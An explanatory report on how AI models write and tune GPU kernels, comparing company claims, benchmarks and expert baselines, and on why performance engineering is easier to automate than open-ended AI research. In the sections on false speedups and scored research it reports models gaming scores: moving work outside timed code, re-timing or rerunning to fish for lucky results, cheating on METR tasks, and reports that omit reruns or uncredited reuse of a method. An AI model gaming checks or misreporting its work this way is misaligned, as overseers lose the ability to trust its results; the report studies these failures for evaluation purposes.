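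The kernels in Meta's case studies ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as PyTorch's versions, but much of the variation comes from the choice of baseline. One example is a convolution, which slides a small filter along a sequence, here a user's recent actions. PyTorch ran it as five kernels, three of which only rearranged data. After 300 search steps, KernelEvolve produced a version with two kernels that left the data in its original order. But engineers already had a workaround that reshapes the data for a faster two-dimensional convolution. The table shows the speedups over both baselines for the input size Meta uses in production.

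| Chip | Speedup over PyTorch's standard version | Speedup over the engineers' workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1.77x | 1.35x |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.30x | 1.62x |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75x | 1.25x |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54x | 1.06x |
| MTIA v3 | 6.54x | 4.71x |

The gains are largest on MTIA, where the existing software is least mature, and they shrink as that software improves. A kernel that converts advertising data into table positions ran up to 4.1 times as fast as PyTorch's version on an older MTIA chip, which didn't support several of the necessary operations, so they had to run on the CPU. On the newer chip, which supports more of them, the kernel was at most 1.36 times as fast as PyTorch's version, and it was slower on the largest batch.

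The kernels are also specialized. The H100 convolution took twice as long as the engineers' workaround on a large input size that Meta had not asked the system to optimize for. In production, Meta's software therefore checks the size of each input and uses the older code when the new kernel would be slower.

Some kernels are valuable because they let a chip run an operation it otherwise couldn't, a benefit that speedups don't measure. Meta's advertising models use over 200 operations to prepare data, and if one of them has no kernel for a chip, that step has to run on separate servers. In one MTIA deployment, this raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds, close to Meta's limit of 100. A missing kernel can also delay a model's launch on a new chip.

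Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), a blog post about the same system, reports gains for whole models. Inference throughput rose by more than 60% for Andromeda, an advertising model on Nvidia GPUs, and training throughput rose by more than 25% for another advertising model on MTIA. Andromeda's earlier version used PyTorch's compiler and the chipmaker's libraries, so the baseline was already partly optimized. A 60% rise in throughput means each request takes 37.5% less GPU time. If the parts of the program run one after another, the kernels KernelEvolve replaced must have taken at least that share of the original time.

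Large language models may offer less room for such gains. They spend most of their computing time on matrix multiplication and attention, which chipmakers and researchers have tuned for years. Meta's advertising models, by contrast, use many unusual operations that no standard library covers. KernelEvolve's kernels ran 3.3 to 4.6 times as fast as PyTorch code on the attention and feed-forward parts of Llama 3.1 8B, but one of the PyTorch baselines used plain attention rather than a tuned version such as FlashAttention.

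Meta has also built a small feedback loop into KernelEvolve. Meta uses records of past searches to train smaller models specialized in writing kernels, with measured speed as the reward. It says these models find good kernels in fewer steps and so produce better training data for the next round, but it doesn't say how much each round improves them.

### How much work people still do

People still choose the problem and decide what counts as success. A user of AlphaEvolve must supply the starting program and the evaluation function, and a poor function would make the search optimize the wrong thing. Dmitrii Batkovich of the software company JetBrains, one of Google's customers, said his engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". At Meta, engineers choose the operation, the chip and the target speed, and someone has to assemble the documentation for each new chip.

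*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a similar division of labor in one entry to a recent kernel-writing contest. Agents wrote and tested the code, while people built the testing tools, collected reference material and set the rules for accepting a change. When progress stalled, people switched between GPT and Claude models or had agents debate each other. The agents did most of the searching, but building the environment they worked in took considerable skill.

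OpenAI describes its kernel work as autonomous but does not say how often engineers intervened. Its broader data on research tasks suggest they may have done so fairly often. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks in the first half of 2026 that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These tasks were not limited to kernels, and kernel work may need less help because a test program can check the results.

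According to the same report, by mid-August 2026 agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. Some of the computing power freed by better kernels therefore goes back into running the agents. None of the three companies has published the cost of the searches behind its production gains.

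For a large training run, the search probably uses little computing time compared with what it saves. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing time to test one program. At that rate, testing 1,000 programs would take 100,000 hours, which a 1% saving would recover over 10 million hours of training. Timing a kernel usually takes far less than 100 hours, so a kernel search should recover its computing time much sooner. The same search might never recover it on a model that a company trains once on a few hundred chips.

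### Comparing the figures

The table converts the main reported gains into the extra output that they allow from the same hardware or the same spending.

| System | What it changed | Reported gain | What the gain covers | Extra output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve (Google) | Rule for tile sizes | 1% less training time | Gemini's training | 1% |
| AlphaEvolve (Google) | Rule for scheduling jobs | 0.7% of resources recovered | Google's whole fleet | 0.7% |
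| AlphaEvolve (Klarna) | Training program | Training speed doubled | One model | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Production kernels | 20% lower cost | Serving | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Draft model | Over 15% higher efficiency | Token generation | Over 15% |
| KernelEvolve (Meta) | Kernels for Nvidia GPUs | Over 60% higher throughput | Inference for one advertising model | Over 60% |
| KernelEvolve (Meta) | Kernels for MTIA | Over 25% higher throughput | Training of one advertising model | Over 25% |

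Companies choose which results to announce and rarely publish searches that found nothing, so these gains are not a fair sample of what AI models achieve on production code. Meta's paper is more open than most. In its tests of basic PyTorch operations, for instance, 50 steps of search produced an addition kernel that ran at only 0.70 times the speed of the existing one.

It is also unclear what engineers would have achieved without AI. They find large gains themselves, such as the 10% that Reflection's engineers saved by switching one kernel. If Google's engineers would have written an equally good tiling rule six months later, AlphaEvolve's contribution was six months of a 1% saving, plus whatever the engineers did with the time it saved them. A fair test would give a team of engineers and an AI system the same kernels and deadline, and none of the three companies has reported such a test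 for its production systems.

A large gain on one model can have little effect on a company's total computing needs if that model uses a small share of its hardware. If Andromeda used 5% of Meta's accelerators, a 60% rise in its throughput would free about 1.9% of all Meta's accelerators. Meta has not published the real share. OpenAI's 20% figure appears to be broader, but the company doesn't say whether it covers all the models it serves or only GPT-5.6.

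## How do model-written kernels fare in tests against expert code?

The best AI agents now write kernels that run about as fast as expert code, and in one recent test, kernels written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were 15% faster on average. Results vary widely with the model, its tools and the operation, and some agents produce kernels many times slower than the experts'. The much larger speedups that companies sometimes publish, such as 52x or 399x, come from tests that start with slow code.

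A speedup over slow code is the product of two factors:

speedup over starting code = (experts' speedup over starting code) × (speedup over experts' code)

Only the second factor matters to a company that already runs expert kernels, which is why production gains are closer to 1% or 20%.

### How slow starting code inflates a speedup

Anthropic has repeatedly given its new Claude models the same exercise. The model must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

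Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a real-world training speedup. Since a chip cannot exceed its peak, code can become 52 times as fast with the same arithmetic and number format only if it starts below 2% of that peak, whereas Beam's pretraining ran at 21%.

Comparisons between models are more informative because every model starts from the same code. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, lists average speedups of 17x for Claude Opus 4.5, 34x for Opus 4.6 and 52x for Mythos Preview.

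The same system card has the 399x figure, which is Mythos Preview's best result on the hard version of a kernel-writing task. Anthropic's estimates of how long a human would need for various speedups put it in perspective:

| Speedup on the kernel task | Equivalent human work |
|---|---|
| 4x | 1 hour |
| 200x | 8 hours |
| 300x | 40 hours |

Most of the possible speedup comes within the first day, and another 32 hours of work add only a factor of 1.5. Mythos Preview's kernel was therefore about 1.3 times as fast as what a person might produce in a week, which is impressive but very different from a 399x speedup.

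The kernel scores also depend on the software around the model. With the standard tools, Opus 4.6 reached 190x, lower than the older Opus 4.5's 252x. With experimental tools, it reached 427x, higher than Mythos Preview's score with the standard tools.

Anthropic has since stopped relying on these tests. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company did not run them on that model because recent models had surpassed the highest human results on many of them.

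*D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, compares the same kernels with both weak and strong baselines. It has 26 tasks from the training and inference of language models, each with a plain PyTorch version and an expert kernel from a project such as FlashAttention or the serving system vLLM. Agents had up to 350 turns per task to write, test and revise kernels for Nvidia's B200 GPU. In a second run, they also received notes that explained the experts' designs but contained none of their code. The table shows the average scores, converted to speedups, of the three models that solved every task.

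| Kernels written by | Speedup over PyTorch | Speedup over experts | Speedup over experts, with design notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48x | 1.15x | 1.43x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25x | 0.59x | 0.99x |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23x | 0.56x | 0.86x |
| Experts | 42x | 1x | 1x |

GPT-5.6 Sol's kernels are much faster than PyTorch, but a company that replaced expert kernels with them would lose almost half its speed on these operations. GPT-6 Astra's kernels achieve a 48x speedup over PyTorch but are only 15% faster than the expert kernels. If a system spent 64% of its time in such kernels, which is the share taken by the five largest operations in Alibaba's traces, a 15% speedup would raise its throughput by about 9%.

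PyTorch can be a strong baseline because, for common operations, it calls libraries that the chipmaker's engineers have tuned. On 100 simple KernelBench tasks, Mai and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol with Ave, their system for guiding agents, and got an average speedup over PyTorch of only 1.10x on an AMD GPU. Individual results ranged from 0.12x to 26x. A speedup over PyTorch therefore means little unless the developer also says what code PyTorch was running.

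### False speedups

Some measured speedups are not real. In Anthropic's training exercise, Mythos Preview moved the computation into a function that the test program called outside the timed part of the run, so the timed part only looked up a finished result. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the task it is supposed to measure. Anthropic excluded the affected runs, and people checked the highest-scoring runs, so the 52x figure should not include this trick. The system card describes the trick only for the training exercise, not for the kernel task.

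A subtler problem arose when an Anthropic employee asked Mythos Preview to speed up some code. After it had finished optimizing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly re-timing identical code to get a lucky result. It recorded a new best of 7.473 microseconds, 1.4% below the stable median of about 7.58 in its own notes. An error that small is negligible for a 400x speedup, but it could account for much of a small gain over expert code.

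An agent can also pass a test without writing the kernel at all. Yang and colleagues found many such cases when they asked six agents to write kernels in FlyDSL, a specialized GPU programming language. Kernels from Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max gave correct results for 85% of input sizes on average, but spent only 44% of their running time in FlyDSL code. Some agents, for example, called PyTorch's existing attention function. That may be sensible in practice, but it is little evidence of an agent's ability to write kernels.

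### Measuring against the chip's limit

Comparing a kernel with its roofline can avoid the problem of weak baselines. Yang and colleagues did this for the 30 operations from Alibaba's inference traces. They divided the roofline time by the kernel's time, took the median over the input sizes that worked, and weighted each operation by its share of GPU time. An operation with no correct kernel scored zero.

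The best agent, GPT-5.5, reached 10.7% of the roofline, and Claude Opus 4.7 was second with 5.9%. The agents did much better on operations limited by memory bandwidth than on those limited by arithmetic. Opus 4.7's median was 21% of the roofline on memory-limited operations and 0.9% on arithmetic-limited ones. Simple memory-limited kernels mainly need to read and write data efficiently, while arithmetic-limited kernels also have to keep the chip's matrix units supplied with data, which takes careful tiling and scheduling. The operations that take the most time in production are mostly arithmetic-limited.

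Expert kernels also fall short of the roofline, so the 10.7% does not mean that they are nine times as fast. On one awkward size of attention input, the kernel in AITER, AMD's library of tuned kernels, reached only about 36% of the roofline.

The roofline also assumes a particular algorithm. This caused a problem when Li and colleagues tried the scoring rule of SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark from NVIDIA. If *t* is the kernel's time, *b* the baseline's time and *r* an estimate of the fastest possible time, the score is:

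score = (b − r) / ((b − r) + (t − r))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the estimated limit scores 1. But the limit is estimated from the arithmetic and memory traffic of the PyTorch version, and an agent may find a method that needs less of both. Suppose the baseline takes 10 milliseconds and the estimated limit is 6. A kernel that takes 4 milliseconds would score 2, but an even faster one that takes 1 millisecond would score −4.

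Li and colleagues saw both kinds of nonsensical score on Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training. The plain version of Muon's main step works on a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix in each of five rounds. The experts' version does most of its computation on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and updates the larger one only twice. Some of the agents' kernels ran faster than the estimated limit, so Li and colleagues dropped the score and compared running times.

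### Measuring against expert kernels

Agents were far behind experts at the start of 2025. That February, *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, a study by the AI evaluation group METR, tested models on an H100 with a revised version of KernelBench. METR had removed 45 flawed tasks and added 14 harder ones based on newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. With METR's agent software, OpenAI's o3-mini sped up the PyTorch code by 1.81x on average, and the best kernels from all the models averaged 2.01x. The original KernelBench entries had averaged 1.05x, and METR attributed most of the improvement to its better software and prompts.

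The starting code was naive PyTorch. METR did not think its agents could replace kernel engineers, and the agents failed when asked to adapt FlashAttention 2 to new requirements. METR estimated that leading AI companies spend about five engineer-years optimizing inference for each model design, while its agents spent at most $35 per task.

By 2026, agents could match expert code on many operations but usually not on the hardest ones. On the median operation in Yang and colleagues' tests, no agent beat the kernels that Alibaba deploys. Opus 4.7 came closest at 0.99 times their speed, GPT-5.5 reached 0.85 times, and the other four agents ranged from 0.12 to 0.33 times. The median treats all operations equally, so Opus 4.7 could score this well and still do very badly on some of the operations that use the most GPU time.

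Yang and colleagues then gave two of the models a profiler, a library of 298 reference kernels, and 244 documents on optimization. When an agent ran out of ideas, the system hid some of the notes on earlier attempts and started a fresh agent from the best kernel so far. With these changes, both models beat the deployed kernels on all three operations tested. Opus 4.7's kernels had run at 0.04 to 0.78 times the speed of the deployed ones, and now ran at 1.17 to 1.31 times their speed.

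This evidence is weaker than it appears. Each comparison used a single input size and a single timed run, and one of the three used the attention size at which the deployed kernel reaches only 36% of the roofline. For one of the other operations, the agent adapted a reference kernel from its library. When Mai and colleagues tested the same system on an AMD chip, it copied AITER's attention kernel from its library instead of developing one. A company that just wants fast code may not mind, but copying an expert kernel can't show that an agent would have found the design itself.

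Mai and colleagues' own system, Ave, addresses a different weakness. A tiled matrix multiplication kernel also has to rearrange the numbers into the order that the chip's matrix units expect, and one mistake can pair the wrong numbers. An ordinary test then shows that the answer is wrong, but not where the error arose. Ave handles this in three steps:

1. The agent labels the numbers in each matrix by their position.
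2. The compiler tracks the labels through every copy and rearrangement.
3. Where two numbers are multiplied, the compiler checks that their labels match. If they don't, it reports an example, including the thread and the data element involved.

The checks for attention take 10 to 40 milliseconds during compilation and don't slow the finished kernel. With GPT-5.6 Sol on AMD's MI300X, Ave reached 89% of the speed of AMD's best library for matrix multiplication, 94% for mixture-of-experts layers and 99% for attention. On Nvidia's H200, it reached 98 to 100% of the speed of leading kernels.

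The checks were essential to the attention result. The full system averaged 588 trillion operations per second. Without the checks, it couldn't fix an error in the arrangement of one matrix and reached only 194 trillion, about the same as when it had only test results and timings. Ave uses optimization methods that experts wrote, and Mai and colleagues did not design it to discover new algorithms. Its results show that agents can reliably apply what experts know, which is enough to catch up with them but probably not to get far ahead.

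### Why the results disagree

The table compares the main results. A value of 1 means that the kernels are as fast as the expert ones.

| Test | Model | Tools | Chip | Speed relative to expert code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | Standard coding agent | Unnamed, not Nvidia | 0.99 (median of 30 operations) |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | Profiler and kernel library | Unnamed, not Nvidia | 1.17–1.31 (three operations) |
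| Mai and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | KernelFalcon, an earlier agent system | AMD MI300X | 0.12–0.55 |
| Mai and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | Ave | AMD MI300X | 0.89–0.99 |
| Mai and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | Ave | Nvidia H200 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard tools | Nvidia B200 | 0.56 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Standard tools | Nvidia B200 | 1.15 |

Much of the spread comes from the tools. On the MI300X, the same model wrote mixture-of-experts kernels that ran at 12% of expert speed with KernelFalcon and 94% with Ave. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much cheaper model, reached 90 to 94% with Ave on all three kinds of kernel, which is better than GPT-5.6 Sol did with any other system, apart from the copied attention kernel. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the other systems, which had only five or ten rounds of optimization each and might have improved with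 more.

The model matters too, especially without special help. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra's kernels were about twice as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol's under the same conditions. The older model seemed to have enough ideas but had more trouble turning its designs into efficient code. When both models described designs without writing code, another language model graded their proposals almost equally, at 73 and 72 out of 100. The experts' notes helped both models, but GPT-6 Astra gained most from the notes on algorithms, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained more from those on low-level techniques than from those on data movement.

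An unfamiliar programming language is a less convincing explanation for the models' scores. Yang and colleagues chose FlyDSL partly because the models had seen almost none of it in training, which probably lowered their scores. But the models learned Ave's language, which was also new to them, from a short reference and some examples. Clear error messages and good documentation may make up for missing training data.

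The chip made little difference when the tools stayed the same. Ave's largest gap between AMD and Nvidia was in matrix multiplication, where it reached 89% of expert speed on AMD and 98% on Nvidia. But no one has run all the systems on the same chip with the same operations, so the exact contribution of each factor is unknown.

Some expert baselines are library kernels, which have to work for many users and input sizes. An agent can tune its kernel for the few sizes in the test, as KernelEvolve did for Meta's production sizes. Some of the agents' lead over experts may come from this specialization rather than from greater engineering skill.

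### Code that few experts have tuned

Agents can be most useful where no expert kernel exists. Biologists use many specialized AI models whose developers can't afford a team of performance engineers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes how Mythos 5.1 sped up seven open-source models of proteins and DNA on an H100, working only from their public code. Mythos wrote custom kernels and stored intermediate results for reuse. The models ran 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast with identical outputs, which would cut the GPU cost of large analyses by an estimated 30 to 60%. The work took days, and Anthropic estimates that a team of engineers would have needed weeks.

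These gains are far smaller than 52x, although the original code was probably not highly tuned. They apply to complete, working models, which were never as slow as the starting code in Anthropic's exercises and may already have used tuned library kernels for much of their computation. The gains are larger than most of those in production at Google, because there was more left to improve.

Model-written kernels can save money even on small projects. In 2025, METR estimated that optimizing a PyTorch program with o3-mini would pay for itself once the program had run for about 27 hours on an H100. A human kernel engineer may charge thousands of dollars per kernel, so hiring one is worthwhile only for programs that run much longer.

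## Why is performance engineering easier to automate than other AI research?

Performance engineering is easier to automate because a program can check each attempt and score it within seconds. In more open-ended research, people have to decide what to look for, which experiments would settle the question and when to give up on an idea. Models did much worse at this kind of research in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote OpenAI's production kernels, but when it had to find a new training method, it achieved only 15% of the gain from a method that people had found. In another test, agents did all the engineering for two research papers, but the experts who graded them rejected both papers.

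AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

### What makes kernels suit automated search

An engineer can set the goal of kernel work in advance, which is to compute the same result in less time. But a kernel has to handle inputs of many sizes, and someone has to decide how much each size matters. A kernel-writing contest at the MLSys 2026 conference scored kernels by their average speedup over all test inputs. The table shows how this scoring method could go wrong with one small and one large input.

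| Kernel | Small input | Large input | Average speedup | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 ms | 10 ms | 1x | 11 ms |
| New kernel A | 0.25 ms | 10 ms | 2.5x | 10.25 ms |
| New kernel B | 1 ms | 5 ms | 1.5x | 6 ms |

Kernel A has the higher score, but kernel B would save far more time if both inputs were equally common.

A new kernel can also be checked against the old code, which already gives the right answer. The comparison can't be exact, because computers round floating-point results, so the order of operations matters. In the standard 16-bit format, (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, while 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. Tests therefore allow a tolerance, which can also let real mistakes through. Sarkar (2026) notes in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* that benchmarks such as KernelBench also test each kernel on only a few inputs of fixed size, so they can miss errors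 that occur only at other sizes.

FpSan, the tool that helped OpenAI check GPT-5.6 Sol's kernels, avoids the rounding problem by replacing floating-point arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of additions makes no difference. Triton's *Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan)* describes the method:

1. FpSan converts the bits of each floating-point number into a whole number. Zero stays 0 and one stays 1.
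2. It runs the trusted kernel and the new one with whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, as a clock does at 12.
3. It converts the results back, and the engineer compares them. Two kernels that do the same algebra should match exactly.

A kernel that differs only in the order it adds numbers passes this test, while one that reads the wrong number usually fails. But FpSan doesn't measure a kernel's accuracy in real use. For example, it ignores the precision lost when a kernel converts numbers between 16-bit formats. The documentation recommends ordinary numerical tests for accuracy and warns that FpSan can't replace checks for race conditions, where the result depends on which thread finishes first.

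Small numerical errors can pass an ordinary test and still add up over a long training run. Suppose a weight starts at 1 and each training step should increase it by 0.001. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so a kernel that stores the weight in this format rounds 1.001 back down to 1. The error in one step is a tenth of KernelBench's tolerance, but after 1,000 steps the weight is still 1 when it should be 2. Engineers usually avoid this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, but a search for speed will favor the 16-bit version because it moves less data. Subtler errors of this kind may show up only in a long training run.

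Rare faults are just as hard to catch on a single chip. If a race condition corrupts one kernel run in a billion, a test of a million runs has a 0.1% chance of finding it. On a cluster of 6,144 GPUs, like the one that trained Beam, the fault would occur about once every 1,600 training steps if each GPU ran the kernel 100 times per step.

Timing gives a score in seconds, but the time of one kernel can be misleading. For example, testing Beam's normalization kernel alone would not have shown that the kernel was delaying communication between GPUs. OpenAI says it checks that changes improve the whole serving system rather than an isolated benchmark.

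Agents can also game a score, as Claude Mythos Preview did when it moved work outside the timed part of Anthropic's training exercise. The problem goes beyond kernels. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a range of tasks and discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of the long tasks. METR estimated that the model could handle tasks 71 hours long, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If agents cheat this often, people have to inspect the best results before using them, which makes the work less automatic.

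Each attempt at a kernel takes little compute, and many GPUs can run attempts in parallel. At AutoKernel's rate of 90 seconds per attempt, 3,000 GPU-hours would be enough for 120,000 attempts. Nearly all of them can fail, because the system needs only one good kernel. Research loses this advantage when testing a change requires a full training run. Beam's pretraining took about 3.2 million GPU-hours, so a developer can't repeat it thousands of times to compare small changes.

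Developers can also use the score as a reward for training better models. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, its own programming languages, but didn't say in its announcement whether measured speed was the reward. Meta does reward its smaller kernel-writing models for speed. A faulty score does more damage in training than in a search. If a search exploits the fault, it produces a bad kernel that an engineer can throw away, but training on the same score teaches the model to exploit such faults in later tasks.

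### Research with a score but no known method

Some research outside performance engineering also has a fixed score. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gives agents the training script for a small language model and counts how many training steps the model needs to reach a set level of performance. The starting version takes 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record is 2,600. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have already beaten human experts on several tasks with automatic scores, including improving the training of small models and using weak models to train stronger ones.

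Prime Intellect tells its agents that a better method exists, which researchers working on a new problem usually don't know. Other benchmarks give agents a similar advantage. *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that they grade an agent's work against a standard that exists because a person has already done the research. Kernel engineers can use the roofline, the hardware's performance limit, to estimate roughly how much improvement is left, but someone looking for a better training method has no such limit to aim for.

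In October 2026, Epoch AI directly tested whether AI models could find a new method. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each tried to beat a strong older method with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

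GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from changes the testers ruled out of scope. Without those changes, and with similar training times, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. This result may understate what Anthropic's models can do, because Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues note.

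This task had a numerical score, so a score alone doesn't make research easy to automate. Each attempt required training a model, which made the feedback much slower and more expensive than a kernel timing. The feedback was also noisy. When the models made little progress, both reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If results are normally distributed, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the method has no effect. Kernel timings also vary by chance, but an engineer can repeat the test in seconds to check whether a fast result was luck.

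The models' reports made the results harder to judge. GPT-5.6 Sol's report left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Both reports described their methods at length, although the methods had little effect and drew on existing work that the reports barely acknowledged.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly recreating SDPO, without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several bad results. A good method can look useless if the model implements it badly, so implementing ideas is a bottleneck as well as finding them.

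### Research with no score

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research questions without an automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results as if for a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling a language model's personality by changing its weights, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data becomes unreliable. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and separate GPU credits.

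The agents handled the engineering without help, except for one bug in the agent software that people had to fix. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired failing GPU systems. Nine of the eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The papers were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the personality paper a 2 and the other paper a 1. The agents began with ideas similar to those in the original papers but tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. The agent working on data tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that no method of the required kind could work. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

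Performance engineering is easier to automate partly because it gives clearer and faster feedback. In other AI research, a failed experiment can mean that the idea is wrong or that the experiment was too weak to show it is right. A kernel with a good design can also be slow, but a profiler helps identify the cause, and another attempt takes little time.

The agents also lacked judgment about how to respond to criticism. In fifteen rounds of revision, their AI reviewer never recommended accepting a paper, and it raised many of the objections human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of starting again. They stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. In kernel work, people make most such judgments before the search begins, when they choose the test inputs and the rule for accepting a change.

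A reliable AI reviewer could supply the missing score, which developers could use to train models to do better research. This experiment can't show whether such a reviewer exists, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some members of the core team also disclose that they were publicly skeptical of runaway self-improvement. But a second run of the data-table question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, had nearly all the same problems. Both this experiment and Epoch AI's used models that have since been surpassed, so they show a gap in mid-2026 rather than a lasting limit.

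### What people still add to kernel work

The MLSys 2026 contest let teams compare autonomous agents with agents that people guide. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contest received 245 submissions of kernels for Nvidia's B200. In the full-agent mode, an agent had to produce the kernel from start to finish. Experts and agents could work together in the agent-assisted mode (*AI-Assisted Gated DeltaNet Optimization on NVIDIA Blackwell*, 2026).

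*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, by a team at Baidu, compares both approaches on all five of the contest's kernels. The table gives speedups over the contest's baseline kernels, which come from FlashInfer, a library for running language models. A gated delta net is an alternative to ordinary attention that needs less computation on long texts.

| Kernel | With human guidance | Autonomous | Guided kernel's advantage |
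|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 29.68x | 14.54x | 2.04x |
| Choosing tokens for sparse attention | 18.05x | 3.81x | 4.74x |
| Gated delta net, reading prompts | 13.70x | 1.03x | 13.25x |
| Mixture-of-experts layer | 1.62x | 0.27x | 6.09x |
| Gated delta net, generating text | 1.12x | 0.83x | 1.35x |

The guided kernels were faster than the autonomous ones in every case, and two of the autonomous kernels were slower than the baseline. In the guided runs, people supplied reference code and redirected the search when it stalled. However, the autonomous runs used a different search system, LoongFlow, so human guidance may not account for the whole difference.

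Other entries suggest that a good autonomous system can do without such guidance. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), an agent-generated kernel for the mixture-of-experts layer ran 1.71 times as fast as the FlashInfer baseline, compared with a top score of 1.68x in the agent-assisted mode. Baidu's autonomous kernel for the same layer reached only 0.27x, although that figure averages the inputs differently.

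Kamahori and colleagues at the University of Washington won first place for gated delta nets in the full-agent mode and second place in the agent-assisted mode. The contest seems to have given separate awards for each mode, so the placings don't show which of the team's kernels was faster. Nobody on the team wrote or edited any kernel code. In the assisted mode, the team mostly gave one-sentence suggestions about what to try next, such as using a different part of the chip or looking at a particular profiler reading. Even the autonomous agents could use a library of GPU programming advice.

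Better models also reduce the time people spend on this kind of work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment where people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model further on new data. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. The experiment doesn't show how much either model helped compared with no AI, because every participant had one.

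### How large is this part of AI research?

Kernel work is a small part of AI research by number of tasks, but its share of research time and progress is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories. The tasks range from deciding whether to scale up a training method to keeping large clusters running. Epoch AI rates how far AI has automated each task but doesn't estimate how much staff time each one takes.

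METR estimated in 2025 that optimizing inference for each model design takes five engineer-years. At a company with 1,000 technical staff and two new designs a year, this would be roughly 1% of staff time. The true share would be higher, since the estimate leaves out work on training kernels, communication and cluster management.

Staff time is also a poor measure of how much the work contributes. A small kernel team can lower the cost of everything a company runs, as OpenAI's 20% saving on serving suggests. But fully automating work that takes 1% of staff time frees only that 1% for other research.

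Models can automate any AI research task that is easy to score reliably in much the same way as performance engineering, such as tuning the settings of a training run. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development consists of improving such scores and how much depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from many small, measurable improvements, models could speed it up considerably even if they can't write a good research paper.

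Success with kernels is weak evidence that AI can automate the rest of AI research. Developers automate measurable tasks first, and benchmarks mostly cover the same tasks, so AI research can look closer to full automation than it is. Epoch AI compares this to searching only under a streetlight. A single model can be much better at performance engineering than at other research. GPT-5.6 Sol cut OpenAI's serving costs but couldn't find a training method close to the one that people had already discovered.

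## Do the gains run out, or do new chips and models renew them?

The gains from tuning any one kernel on one chip run out, often quickly. New chips, number formats and model designs then make the old kernels inefficient, so they have to be tuned again. These renewed gains keep a company's computing power higher than it would otherwise be, but probably don't make it grow faster. For example, if AI models tuned the software for each new chip in one month instead of 18, a company might get about 19% more work out of every chip generation, but that gain would not compound from one generation to the next.

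### Why one kernel's gains run out

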